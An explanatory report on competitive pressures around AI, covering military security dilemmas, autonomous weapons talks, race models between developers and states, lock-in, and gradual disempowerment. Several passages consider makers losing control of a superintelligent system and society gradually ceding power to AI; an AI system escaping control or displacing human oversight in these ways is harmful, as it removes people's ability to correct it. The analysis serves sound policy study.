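In military affairs, a gain for one country is more often a threat to another. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When a state arms itself for defence, its neighbours cannot be sure it will not attack, so they arm too, and everyone may end up less safe even if nobody wanted a war. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and other states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

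AI can pressure rival countries to match each other's adoption by speeding up military decisions. Suppose two countries each need 20 minutes to find a target, check it and fire. One buys AI that cuts this to five minutes, because it wants to destroy enemy launchers before they can fire on its cities. The other now fears losing its launchers before it can use them, so it uses AI to cut its own time to five minutes. Neither has gained an advantage, and each has 15 fewer minutes to discover that it is about to fire on the wrong target.

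Even a purely protective step can push an opponent to adopt AI. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which the other side can jam. Armies install jammers to protect their soldiers, but this gives their opponents a reason to build drones that can choose targets without an operator. In cyber operations, defence and attack can require the same tool. An AI system that finds flaws in a country's own software, so that engineers can repair them, also finds the flaws in other countries' copies of that software.

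These examples meet Jervis's condition that outsiders cannot tell defence from attack. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by examining a drone from the outside whether its software lets it strike without permission, and an update could change that overnight. It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier than defending, because AI also guides the interceptors that shoot drones down.

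American policy reflects a fear of moving too slowly. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban any type of weapon. Later that year the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems to counter China's advantage in numbers. The AI Action Plan calls for regular comparisons of AI adoption by American and rival military and intelligence services. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI that does not fully behave as people intend.

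Chinese leaders express a similar fear. In their 2019 defence white paper, they wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and that their army still lagged far behind the world's leading forces. One of the State Council's aims for AI Plus is a greater ability to use AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". Each government points to the other's strength, and both may be sincere. Sincere fear is what distinguishes a security dilemma from a plan of conquest, although the two can look alike from outside.

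### The talks on autonomous weapons

Militaries can use AI in autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed for more than a decade. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone whose pilot decides when to fire is therefore not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that an arms race is speeding their spread and that users will probably not know whom, when or where the weapons will strike.

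The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to its chair, a group of government experts adopted a report on three years of work by consensus on 4 September 2026. The experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on such rules.

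At the review conference that ended on 21 November, governments gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, rather than starting negotiations on a binding treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules on a short timetable and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The existing treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nonetheless called the outcome a "significant achievement" because a binding instrument remains possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

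China's position is harder to classify than those of the three opponents. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed banning only weapons that meet several conditions at once, including that humans cannot stop the weapon once it has started. Few armies want a weapon they cannot stop, so such a ban would restrict very little.

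The support for negotiations is evidence that some governments don't feel compelled to have autonomous weapons. But a country gives up little by supporting a ban if neither it nor its enemies have these weapons. Support from states such as Russia would be far stronger evidence, because they would be giving up weapons they expect to use.

### Depending on foreign AI

A government may also fear that a foreign company, or the government behind it, will cut off its access to AI, raise the price or read its data. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* warns that smaller economies could become permanently dependent on foreign platforms, models and norms. AI companies with large home markets gain users, data and investment faster than others, and the World Bank expects these advantages to grow.

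This fear can lead a government either to adopt AI or to refuse it, depending on how likely it thinks a cut-off is and what alternatives it has. Suppose a foreign system is worth 10 a year to a ministry, but the ministry loses 30 if the supplier withdraws it, because it no longer has staff who can do the work by hand. If the probability of a cut-off is q, the foreign system's expected value is 10(1 − q) − 30q, or 10 − 40q. A domestic system that nobody abroad can switch off is worth 6.

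| Chance of a cut-off | Value of the foreign system | Best choice with a domestic system | Best choice without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | Foreign | Foreign |
| 15% | 4 | Domestic | Foreign |
| 30% | −2 | Domestic | Refuse |

A country that can build its own AI adopts it as its fear grows, while a country that can't may do better to refuse AI. This assumes that the domestic system already exists. A government that still has to create one also needs customers for it, so it has a reason to push adoption at home.

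American controls on AI chips gave China a reason to make its own, and Xinhua reports that the country has begun using its first domestically built cluster of 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. In its Apply AI strategy, the European Union likewise urges public bodies to buy European AI. When governments reject AI, they usually reject one supplier's products rather than AI in general. In February 2025, for example, Australia banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices, but officials could still use American ones.

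Dependence is also less severe where switching is easy. The World Bank notes that users in developing countries can easily move between AI providers, and that free, open tools are available. In the example above, a ministry that could change supplier within a week might lose 1 from a cut-off instead of 30, which would make the foreign system the best choice at all three levels of risk. The World Bank recommends that the countries least ready for AI rely mostly on foreign data centres and existing models, because building their own would cost too much.

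### How quickly a non-adopter would fall behind

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives a low estimate for the United States. He assumes that AI can affect about 20% of work and that firms will find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all work. AI lowers the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

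Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs (2023) estimated that AI could raise American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. They assume that AI can take over about a quarter of all work and that most of the workers it displaces find other productive jobs. Their ten years begin once AI is in wide use, whereas Acemoglu's begin immediately. If AI took over a quarter of the work in Acemoglu's calculation, the gain would rise from 0.66% to about 3.6% over the decade. The amount of work that AI takes over explains much of the gap between the estimates, and the rest comes mainly from larger savings on each task and from what displaced workers go on to produce.

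The table shows what these estimates imply for a country that used no AI for ten years while an otherwise identical country adopted it. The middle row uses the 0.6 points a year that executives expected in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, extended to a decade.

| Estimate | Extra growth per year | Shortfall after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | 0.7% |
| Executives' forecasts | 0.6 points | 6% |
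| Briggs and Kodnani | 1.5 points | 14% |

A shortfall of 14% would be painful, but few voters would notice one of 0.7%. By Kang's figures, Japan's economy grew from $4.7 trillion in 1990 to $6.2 trillion in 2019, but would have reached about $11 trillion at a normal growth rate of 3%. Japan's shortfall over those three decades was far larger than the 14% in the high estimate for one decade, yet it remained a rich country. It did lose its chance of overtaking the United States, which is the kind of loss Ding's theory is about.

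A country also loses less by waiting than by refusing AI for good. On the high estimate, a country that waited five years would be about 7% behind when it began adopting, and it could then buy cheaper systems and copy what had worked elsewhere. If Ding is right that general-purpose technologies take decades to pay off, it may lose even less in the early years of a delay, because countries that adopted earlier would still be reorganising. It could lose more if building the necessary skills takes so long that it stays behind.

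Both estimates could prove too low. They are based on evidence about AI systems from 2023 or earlier, which could do much less than today's, and neither allows for AI speeding up scientific research. If AI sped up research substantially, and the benefits stayed within the countries that adopted it, the gap could widen every year. National averages also hide losses in particular industries. The World Bank points out that developing countries compete with one another for exports, so one that adopts AI slowly could lose orders to its neighbours well before its overall growth suffers.

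Adopting AI will not save all of those exports. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with software, the Philippines loses the work however much AI Filipino firms use. The World Bank warns that such losses could limit good office jobs in poorer countries before they become rich, and that investing in AI too early could divert money from more urgent needs. It recommends that the least prepared countries start with electricity, affordable internet and basic digital skills, which would be worth having even if AI proves less useful than expected.

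## When restraint can hold between rivals

A country that adopts AI late may still catch up, but rivals in frontier development may get no second chance if the first to build a powerful enough system wins everything. Most models of AI races assume that the winner does take everything. In these models, whether rivals slow down or take more care depends on how dangerous they believe the race to be, how soon each would notice that the other had broken a promise, and whether they would still be competing afterwards.

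### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a losing team, where e measures hostility. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

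Suppose two teams are fully hostile (e = 1), µ = 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team takes full precautions, the other does best to cut its safety level from 1 to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. The first team's best response is then to cut its own safety to about 0.70, and the cuts continue until both safety levels reach 0.5.

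At that point, cutting safety by another 0.01 would make a team 0.01 more likely to win. Winning is worth 0.5 to the team, so its expected payoff would rise by 0.005. But its AI would also be 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.005. Neither team gains by cutting safety further. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would have been with full precautions.

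When n teams know nothing about capabilities, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams (n) or more hostility (e) therefore reduce safety. A larger µ raises safety because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table applies the model's formulas with µ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
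|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners is to their advantage. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team lowers its safety just enough that the second has no reason to overtake it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3. A smaller lead means less safety, so close races are the most dangerous.

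Adding teams does not always raise the risk. If µ is 10 and each hostile team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety under those conditions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. In most cases, though, fewer teams are safer, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that groups merge or agree on common aims. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more developers similarly shifts its resources towards speed.

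Nobody knows µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The teams also choose only once, so none of them can respond to a rival's recklessness or care.

### Rivals who meet again

Repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Two firms might play round after round with the payoffs used earlier (4 for defecting alone, 3 for joint restraint and 2 for joint defection). Each holds back as long as the other does, but if either defects, the other defects in every later round. A firm that defects gains one point now and loses one point in each round after that.

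Let d be the value today of a point in the next round. The later losses add up to d + d² + d³ and so on, which equals d/(1 − d). They cancel the gain of 1 point if d is at least one half. Restraint therefore holds if each firm values the next round at least half as much as this one. For each firm, d depends on how patient the firm is and how likely it thinks a next round is. A firm that would value next year's profits at 90% of this year's, but sees only an even chance of still being in business, has a d of 0.45 and will defect.

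Slow detection makes restraint harder. If a firm can defect for k rounds before its rival notices, it gains a point in each of those rounds, and restraint holds only if d to the power k is at least one half. If d is 0.8, the firms can tolerate a delay of three rounds (0.8³ = 0.51) but not four (0.8⁴ = 0.41).

Restraint is harder to sustain when a lead can end the contest, because the loser can no longer retaliate. Suppose a firm that defects for one round has a probability q of winning outright, after which it earns 4 in every round. With d at 0.8, restraint fails once q exceeds 37.5%. Once q reaches 50%, a defector gains an extra point at the start and can still expect an average of at least 3 in each later round, as much as restraint would have given it, so restraint fails however patient the firms are. Restraint also fails if both firms know which round will be the last. Neither will hold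 back in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

An AI lead might not end the contest. A Lowy Institute commentary argues that if American laboratories achieved superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, so the United States would gain a monopoly only if its lead were immediately decisive.

### A danger that both sides share

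Restraint is easier if a race could ruin both rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that face this shared danger and decide at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. The firms can race at full speed or keep to the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

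Some invented numbers show how the danger affects the outcome. Suppose that a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits by 40% a year, its rival's lowers them by 20%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both race, their profits grow by 20% a year until a disaster ends them. If both pace, profits grow by 10% a year without danger. (The example assumes that the risk is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety research.)

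| Yearly risk of disaster in a race | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | They race, because even the faster, riskier growth is worth more to both. |
| 10% to 20% | They may pace or race. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. |
| Above 20% | They can pace, and permanent racing cannot last, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. |

In this example, neither firm would slow down at a 9% yearly chance of catastrophe, a risk that would alarm most governments. The firms count only their own lost profits. The harm to everyone else is an externality, so profit-seeking firms may keep racing at a level of danger the public would never accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms took these wider losses into account. Faster safety research also helps, because it reduces what a firm gives up by pacing.

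In the middle range, pacing depends on how soon each firm learns what the other is doing. AI companies use new systems internally before they release them, so a firm could build a hidden lead that lasts even after its rival finds out and retaliates. With future profits discounted at 25% a year and a yearly risk of 15%, the firms in the example can keep pacing if each discovers the other's hidden progress within about four years. If the risk is 11%, they must discover it within about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

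This need not contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which knowing more about rivals adds to the danger, because the teams in that model have no agreement to protect. A team that learns how strong its rival is may see a reason to cut corners. If the two have an agreement, though, a team that can confirm its rival has kept it has a reason to keep it too.

### Is a race between states an assurance game?

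Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue for restraint between governments. They accept, for the sake of argument, the beliefs of those who advocate a race. These advocates believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their survival first.

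They argue that, on those assumptions, a race is extremely dangerous. A state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack its rival's data centres before the rival finished. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and progress fast enough to give such an advantage would leave them little time to develop controls. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would hold overwhelming power over their own country. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds the system, which makes the contest an assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. By contrast, Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that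 faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with payoffs for two states, which get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from restraint and 1 + p from racing. Restraint is better once p exceeds one ninth, or about 11%, so a state could have reason to hold back even if its checks on the rival were far from perfect.

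Another of their examples is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers equally bad. The United States therefore builds, because building gives it a 90% chance of avoiding the worst outcomes, compared with 80% if it holds back. It would need to be more than 90% confident of Chinese restraint to stop, up from 11% in the earlier example. This is still an assurance game, because the United States would hold back if it were sure that China would too. Knowing that the contest is an assurance game is therefore little help in judging how hard restraint would be to achieve.

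Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make cooperation on safety between developers more likely. They apply to states as well:

- High trust: each side expects the other to cooperate.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both cooperate.
- Low exposure: a side that cooperates alone loses little.
- Low advantage: a side that defects alone gains little.
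- Shared downside: both suffer badly if neither cooperates.

The last four correspond to the payoffs in the games, and trust is the probability p. A side cooperates when p × (upside − advantage) is greater than (1 − p) × (downside − exposure), where each word stands for the payoff in that situation. In Katzke and Futerman's first example this is 8p > 1 − p, so p must again exceed one ninth. In a prisoner's dilemma the advantage exceeds the upside, so the left side is negative and no level of trust is enough for a side to cooperate.

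### Rivals who disagree about the danger

The case for an assurance game assumes that both sides see the danger in the same way. Experts disagree about the danger, so governments and companies may too, and rivals who disagree can see the same contest as different games. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how. Two developers who both take precautions get 59 each, and one who takes them alone gets 5.4. A developer who skips precautions gets 121.6 if its rival takes them and 68 if its rival skips them too. These payoffs account for the risk that a developer who skips precautions loses everything.

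| Believed risk of losing everything | No precautions, careful rival | No precautions, careless rival | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 61 | No dilemma: both do better without precautions |
| 30% | 85 | 48 | A prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 36 | 20 | An assurance game |
| 95% | 6 | 3 | Precautions are best whatever the rival does |

Suppose one developer puts the risk at 70% and the other at 30%. The first would keep an agreement to be careful, but the second would break it. If the first knows this, it will also skip precautions, because a payoff of 20 is better than 5.4. So one sincere optimist can start a race that a worried rival feels obliged to join. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks and about how far interests conflict. Shared evidence may help when the disagreement is honest, but a company that profits from speed has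 a reason to understate the danger.

A binding rule can substitute for trust, though it may do harm if the danger is small. *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams that skip precautions save money and move faster, but may be caught and lose their customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a two-team version of this game.

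In a short race between two teams, the final prize may matter far more than anything they earn on the way. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, it reaches the prize in two thirds of the time but may lose it in a disaster. When the risk of disaster is below a third, both teams do better if neither takes precautions, and a rule requiring them would delay the benefits for too little protection. Between a third and about 78%, both would do better if both took precautions, but a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to take or skip them will skip them, so a rule helps. Above 78%, such a team will take precautions without a rule. These limits count only the teams' own losses, so if a disaster would also hurt the public, a rule becomes worthwhile at a lower risk.

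In a long race, earnings along the way and the chance of exposure matter more. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round and precautions cost a team 1. Two careful teams earn 1 each. A team that secretly skips precautions earns 2.4 if it isn't caught and nothing if it is. Once the chance of exposure passes about 58%, taking precautions is the better choice whatever the rival does. Good inspections could then be enough without a limit on speed.

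### Whether China is in the race

Rivals may also want different things. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke dispute the idea that the United States and China are racing each other to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental tasks. They argue that American companies are racing one another. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near, they write, and the country's leaders have neither made it a national priority nor funded anything like the Manhattan Project. China's plans aim to spread AI through its economy.

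Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, notes that the AI Plus plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In its latest five-year plan, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The article also describes who benefits from talk of a race. It cites a New Yorker report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

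Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing in it could make it come true. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is seeking permanent dominance, they have a new reason to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), by contrast, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, sets out the evidence that China is racing. The head of the Chinese company DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI his company's ultimate goal. Alibaba planned to spend about $52 billion on computing over three years, more than it had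 spent in the previous decade. On this view, Chinese companies have the ambition to build AGI but lack advanced chips.

ChinaTalk found the sceptical side of the debate stronger, especially on government policy, but some of its evidence is now out of date. The sceptic said nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, and China has since begun using one made with domestic processors. American companies still plan to spend far more than Chinese ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that four American companies have announced for 2026 at $650 billion, while Alibaba plans to spend about $17 billion a year.

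Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke therefore have the better evidence about what China's government intends, though their case about some Chinese companies is weaker. But a cautious rival also considers what China could do if its leaders changed their minds. Data centres built to spread AI through the economy could later serve another purpose.

If they are right, though, the usual argument for racing is much weaker. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States would have no reason to race against China if China were unaware of what superintelligence could do. A race mainly between American companies would also be easier to slow, because one government has authority over all of them.

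### Where there is no single prize

Ordinary adopters rarely compete for a prize that one of them can win permanently. An article in Lawfare argues that even military competition in AI has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies to adoption only in special cases, such as when two firms cut short the testing of an AI service to win an exclusive contract.

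The repeated game carries over better, because a shop or law firm that adopts AI seldom leaves its competitors unable to respond. But retaliation works best among a few rivals who can watch one another, and Falk and Tsoukalas pointed out that it is hard to observe how much work a rival automates. Agreements among larger groups are also more fragile. If each firm has a 1% chance per round of breaking an agreement by accident, the chance that at least one does so is 2% with two firms and 64% with 101. If everyone then retaliates by adopting AI, the firms that kept the agreement suffer along with the one that broke it. Parents in one school class are few enough to try such an agreement, though they would struggle to check what happens in one another's homes.

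Ordinary adopters of AI mostly do not face the shared danger. A company that uses AI to write its invoices does not risk a disaster that would also destroy its competitors, so it lacks the fear that makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Adopters may lose sales or skills together, as in the models of automation and homework, but those losses build up slowly and do not always outweigh the advantage of adopting alone. However, adopters also risk less by holding back, since a firm that waits may lose some customers, whereas a state that faces a superintelligent rival might lose its independence.

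Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to superintelligence and consider arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. Inspectors could hardly tell military from civilian uses of a general-purpose system, and because both armies and businesses would depend on it, inspections would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. A superintelligence project would be easier to single out, since it would need enormous data centres and the economy would not yet rely on it. That advantage would shrink if developers learned to train such systems with far less computing power or across many smaller sites. Until then, a government could agree not to build superintelligence and still urge its hospitals and factories to use existing AI.

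## Why adoption is hard to reverse

A firm may lose little by waiting to adopt AI, but after using it for years, the firm may be unable to return to its old way of working at the old cost. Economists use the term lock-in for cases where the cost of switching, or the benefit of using what others use, keeps people with an earlier choice although an alternative would be better. The economist Brian Arthur showed that a whole market can settle on an inferior technology, because mass use brings each user shared experience, compatible products and lower prices. If AI works this way, people may keep using it even after they all come to wish they had less of it, because each would lose too much by stopping.

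### What makes going back expensive

Money already spent can keep a firm using AI that it would not buy again. Suppose staff can do a firm's invoicing for 60 a year, while an AI system costs 100 to install and 20 a year to run. Over two years the staff cost 120 and the AI costs 140, so the firm should keep its staff. But if it has already paid the 100, it compares 40 to run the AI with 120 for staff, and keeps the AI. This matters most to the companies that build data centres. Once a centre exists, its owner would rather cut prices than leave it idle, as long as customers pay more than its running costs. Most adopters have invested far less and can cancel a subscription.

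Undoing work that has been redesigned around AI is harder than cancelling a subscription, but most firms that use AI use it too lightly to have redesigned much. Surveys of how deeply firms use AI do not measure how difficult or expensive it would be for them to remove it.

Skills can decay, or people may never learn them. In the field experiment that the parents read about, students who had used AI without restriction later did worse when they worked alone. Those students were teenagers learning mathematics, and experienced adults may forget more slowly. Training can also shrink before AI can do the job, because firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment, and it makes the takeover more likely. If the shortfall in employment among young people in exposed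 occupations lasts, it could leave fewer people able to check or replace AI in ten years, because fewer juniors are gaining experience now.

Sellers and investors can become dependent too. Ramp's data suggest that a small group of heavy spenders provides most of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. If so, these developers currently depend on a few heavy users more than most users depend on the developers. Investors who have paid for future AI profits would also lose money if customers went back to doing the work themselves.

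### Firms that hired people back

Employers often report refilling jobs they cut because of AI. In February 2026, Careerminds, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, polled 600 human resources professionals whose organisations had made layoffs in the previous year. According to HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, 32.7% of the organisations that had cut jobs because of AI had already refilled between a quarter and a half of them, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. The HR Digest, which reports the same figures, adds that about half of the respondents saw the need to rehire within six months. Nearly a third said that bringing the roles back cost more than cutting them had saved, so the expense did not stop those firms from reversing the cuts.

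Careerminds has a commercial interest in layoffs that employers regret, and other studies give lower figures. TechSpot reports that in some of them, roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of those workers or regretted the decision. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will hire people for similar work under different job titles. But it says the wider economy influenced most of the recent cuts. A firm that blamed AI for layoffs it would have made anyway may rehire when business improves, and that rehiring is not evidence of whether AI could do the work.

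Many firms would lose little by reversing adoption. In a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 80% reported workforce reductions, but the reductions did not correlate with higher returns (described in Angelo 2026).

A firm can rehire workers without abandoning AI, however. An insurer may take back ten claims handlers and keep the chatbot meant to replace them. It can rehire only while people who know the work are still looking for jobs. TechSpot warns that the return of experienced staff may not help those seeking entry-level jobs. If an insurer stops training claims handlers today, it could have nobody to rehire in 15 years.

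### When people stop checking

A firm can keep all its staff and still become dependent if they stop checking what AI produces. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how this happens. Each user chooses one of five ways of working:

- using AI's answers as material for her own reasoning
- developing an answer with AI over several rounds
- checking every output before using it
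- checking only when the stakes are high
- accepting what AI produces by default

With experience, a user changes how she uses AI, depending on how competent it seems, how many errors she notices and how much effort checking takes. Someone who mainly wants to produce a lot and trusts AI from the start checks little, so she notices few errors. This confirms her trust, and she settles into accepting everything. A wary user keeps checking, though she may come to check only important work. A user who wants to understand the subject delegates more as her trust grows and less when she finds mistakes.

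Everyone benefits when other people check their own work, because reliable reports are easier to build on, but each person saves time by not checking hers. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma and describes three states a population could settle into: nearly everyone delegates, a stubborn minority keeps checking, or employers and professions impose rules on disclosure and sources.

In the model, mass delegation lasts because a user who delegates gets a payoff of P(n)/C + rn. Here n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes and r is the gain from each additional person who works the same way. Beyond some level of use, P falls because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Hila gives no values, so those in this example are invented. Unchecked work takes one hour. Checked work takes two and has a quality of 10, or 5 per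 hour. Everyone, including those who check, also gains up to 4 points from working as others do, for example because deadlines suit one speed or the other.

| Share who delegate | Quality of unchecked work | Payoff from delegating | Payoff from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 75% | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 100% | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Each user gets 9 if everyone checks and 6 if everyone delegates. But once everyone delegates, a person who starts checking alone gets only 5. More than a quarter of users would have to start together before checking became the better choice. If years of delegation weakened their judgement, so that the quality of checked work fell from 10 to 6, checking would be the better choice only if more than 62.5% of users did it. Users would still be better off if they all returned to checking, at 7 each, but many more of them would have to agree to switch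 together.

With these numbers the users are in an assurance game, so a promise among enough of them could hold. It would not hold in the prisoner's dilemma that Hila describes, where only a rule with penalties would help. The example also needs some people who delegate regardless of what others do, or the population would never pass the tipping point. Hila's trusting, output-minded users could be those people. The model assumes that delegation erodes skill but does not measure the effect. Hila also acknowledges that mass delegation could collapse if errors pile up and buyers can no longer tell careful work from careless work.

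### Gradual disempowerment

Hila's users could still agree to start checking again. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a whole society might lose the power to change course, without any AI system seizing control or suddenly becoming more capable. They first explain why economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another, which they consider easier to overlook, is that none of these systems can run without human work and cooperation.

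In the American economy, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of output goes to workers. People therefore mostly produce things for other people. If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that kept human staff and close human oversight would lose to firms that did not. Wages would shrink, so workers would have less to spend and less influence over what firms produce.

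Governments need people as taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers. Suppose a country's schools cost 10 a year and raise its wage-tax revenue by a quarter. If wage taxes would bring in 60 without the schools, the schools add 15, more than they cost. If AI cuts that 60 to 12, they add only 3, and a government that cared only about revenue would close them. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, which automated surveillance and weapons would not do. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI what to enact and even what the law already says.

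Culture changes in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could spread ideas without human followers. Many people would welcome these systems because they offer patience and affection that other people often cannot.

These changes reinforce one another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which helps it replace more. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If a government taxed AI profits and shared them out, citizens would still have incomes, but they would depend for them on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

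At the milder end of this process, people are comfortable but have little say. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the states around them. At the extreme, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities.

Each step depends on AI outcompeting people at almost everything, and the economic data do not yet show this. Labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for more than a century, and most executives report that AI has had no effect on employment so far. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the result as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means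 of regaining it, so dependence on AI is not enough.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about governments, drawing a comparison with countries that live on oil or minerals. Such countries often neglect their people because their revenue doesn't depend on having an educated population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, since it could also replace the workers and soldiers these countries still need and, unlike oil or minerals, would never run out.

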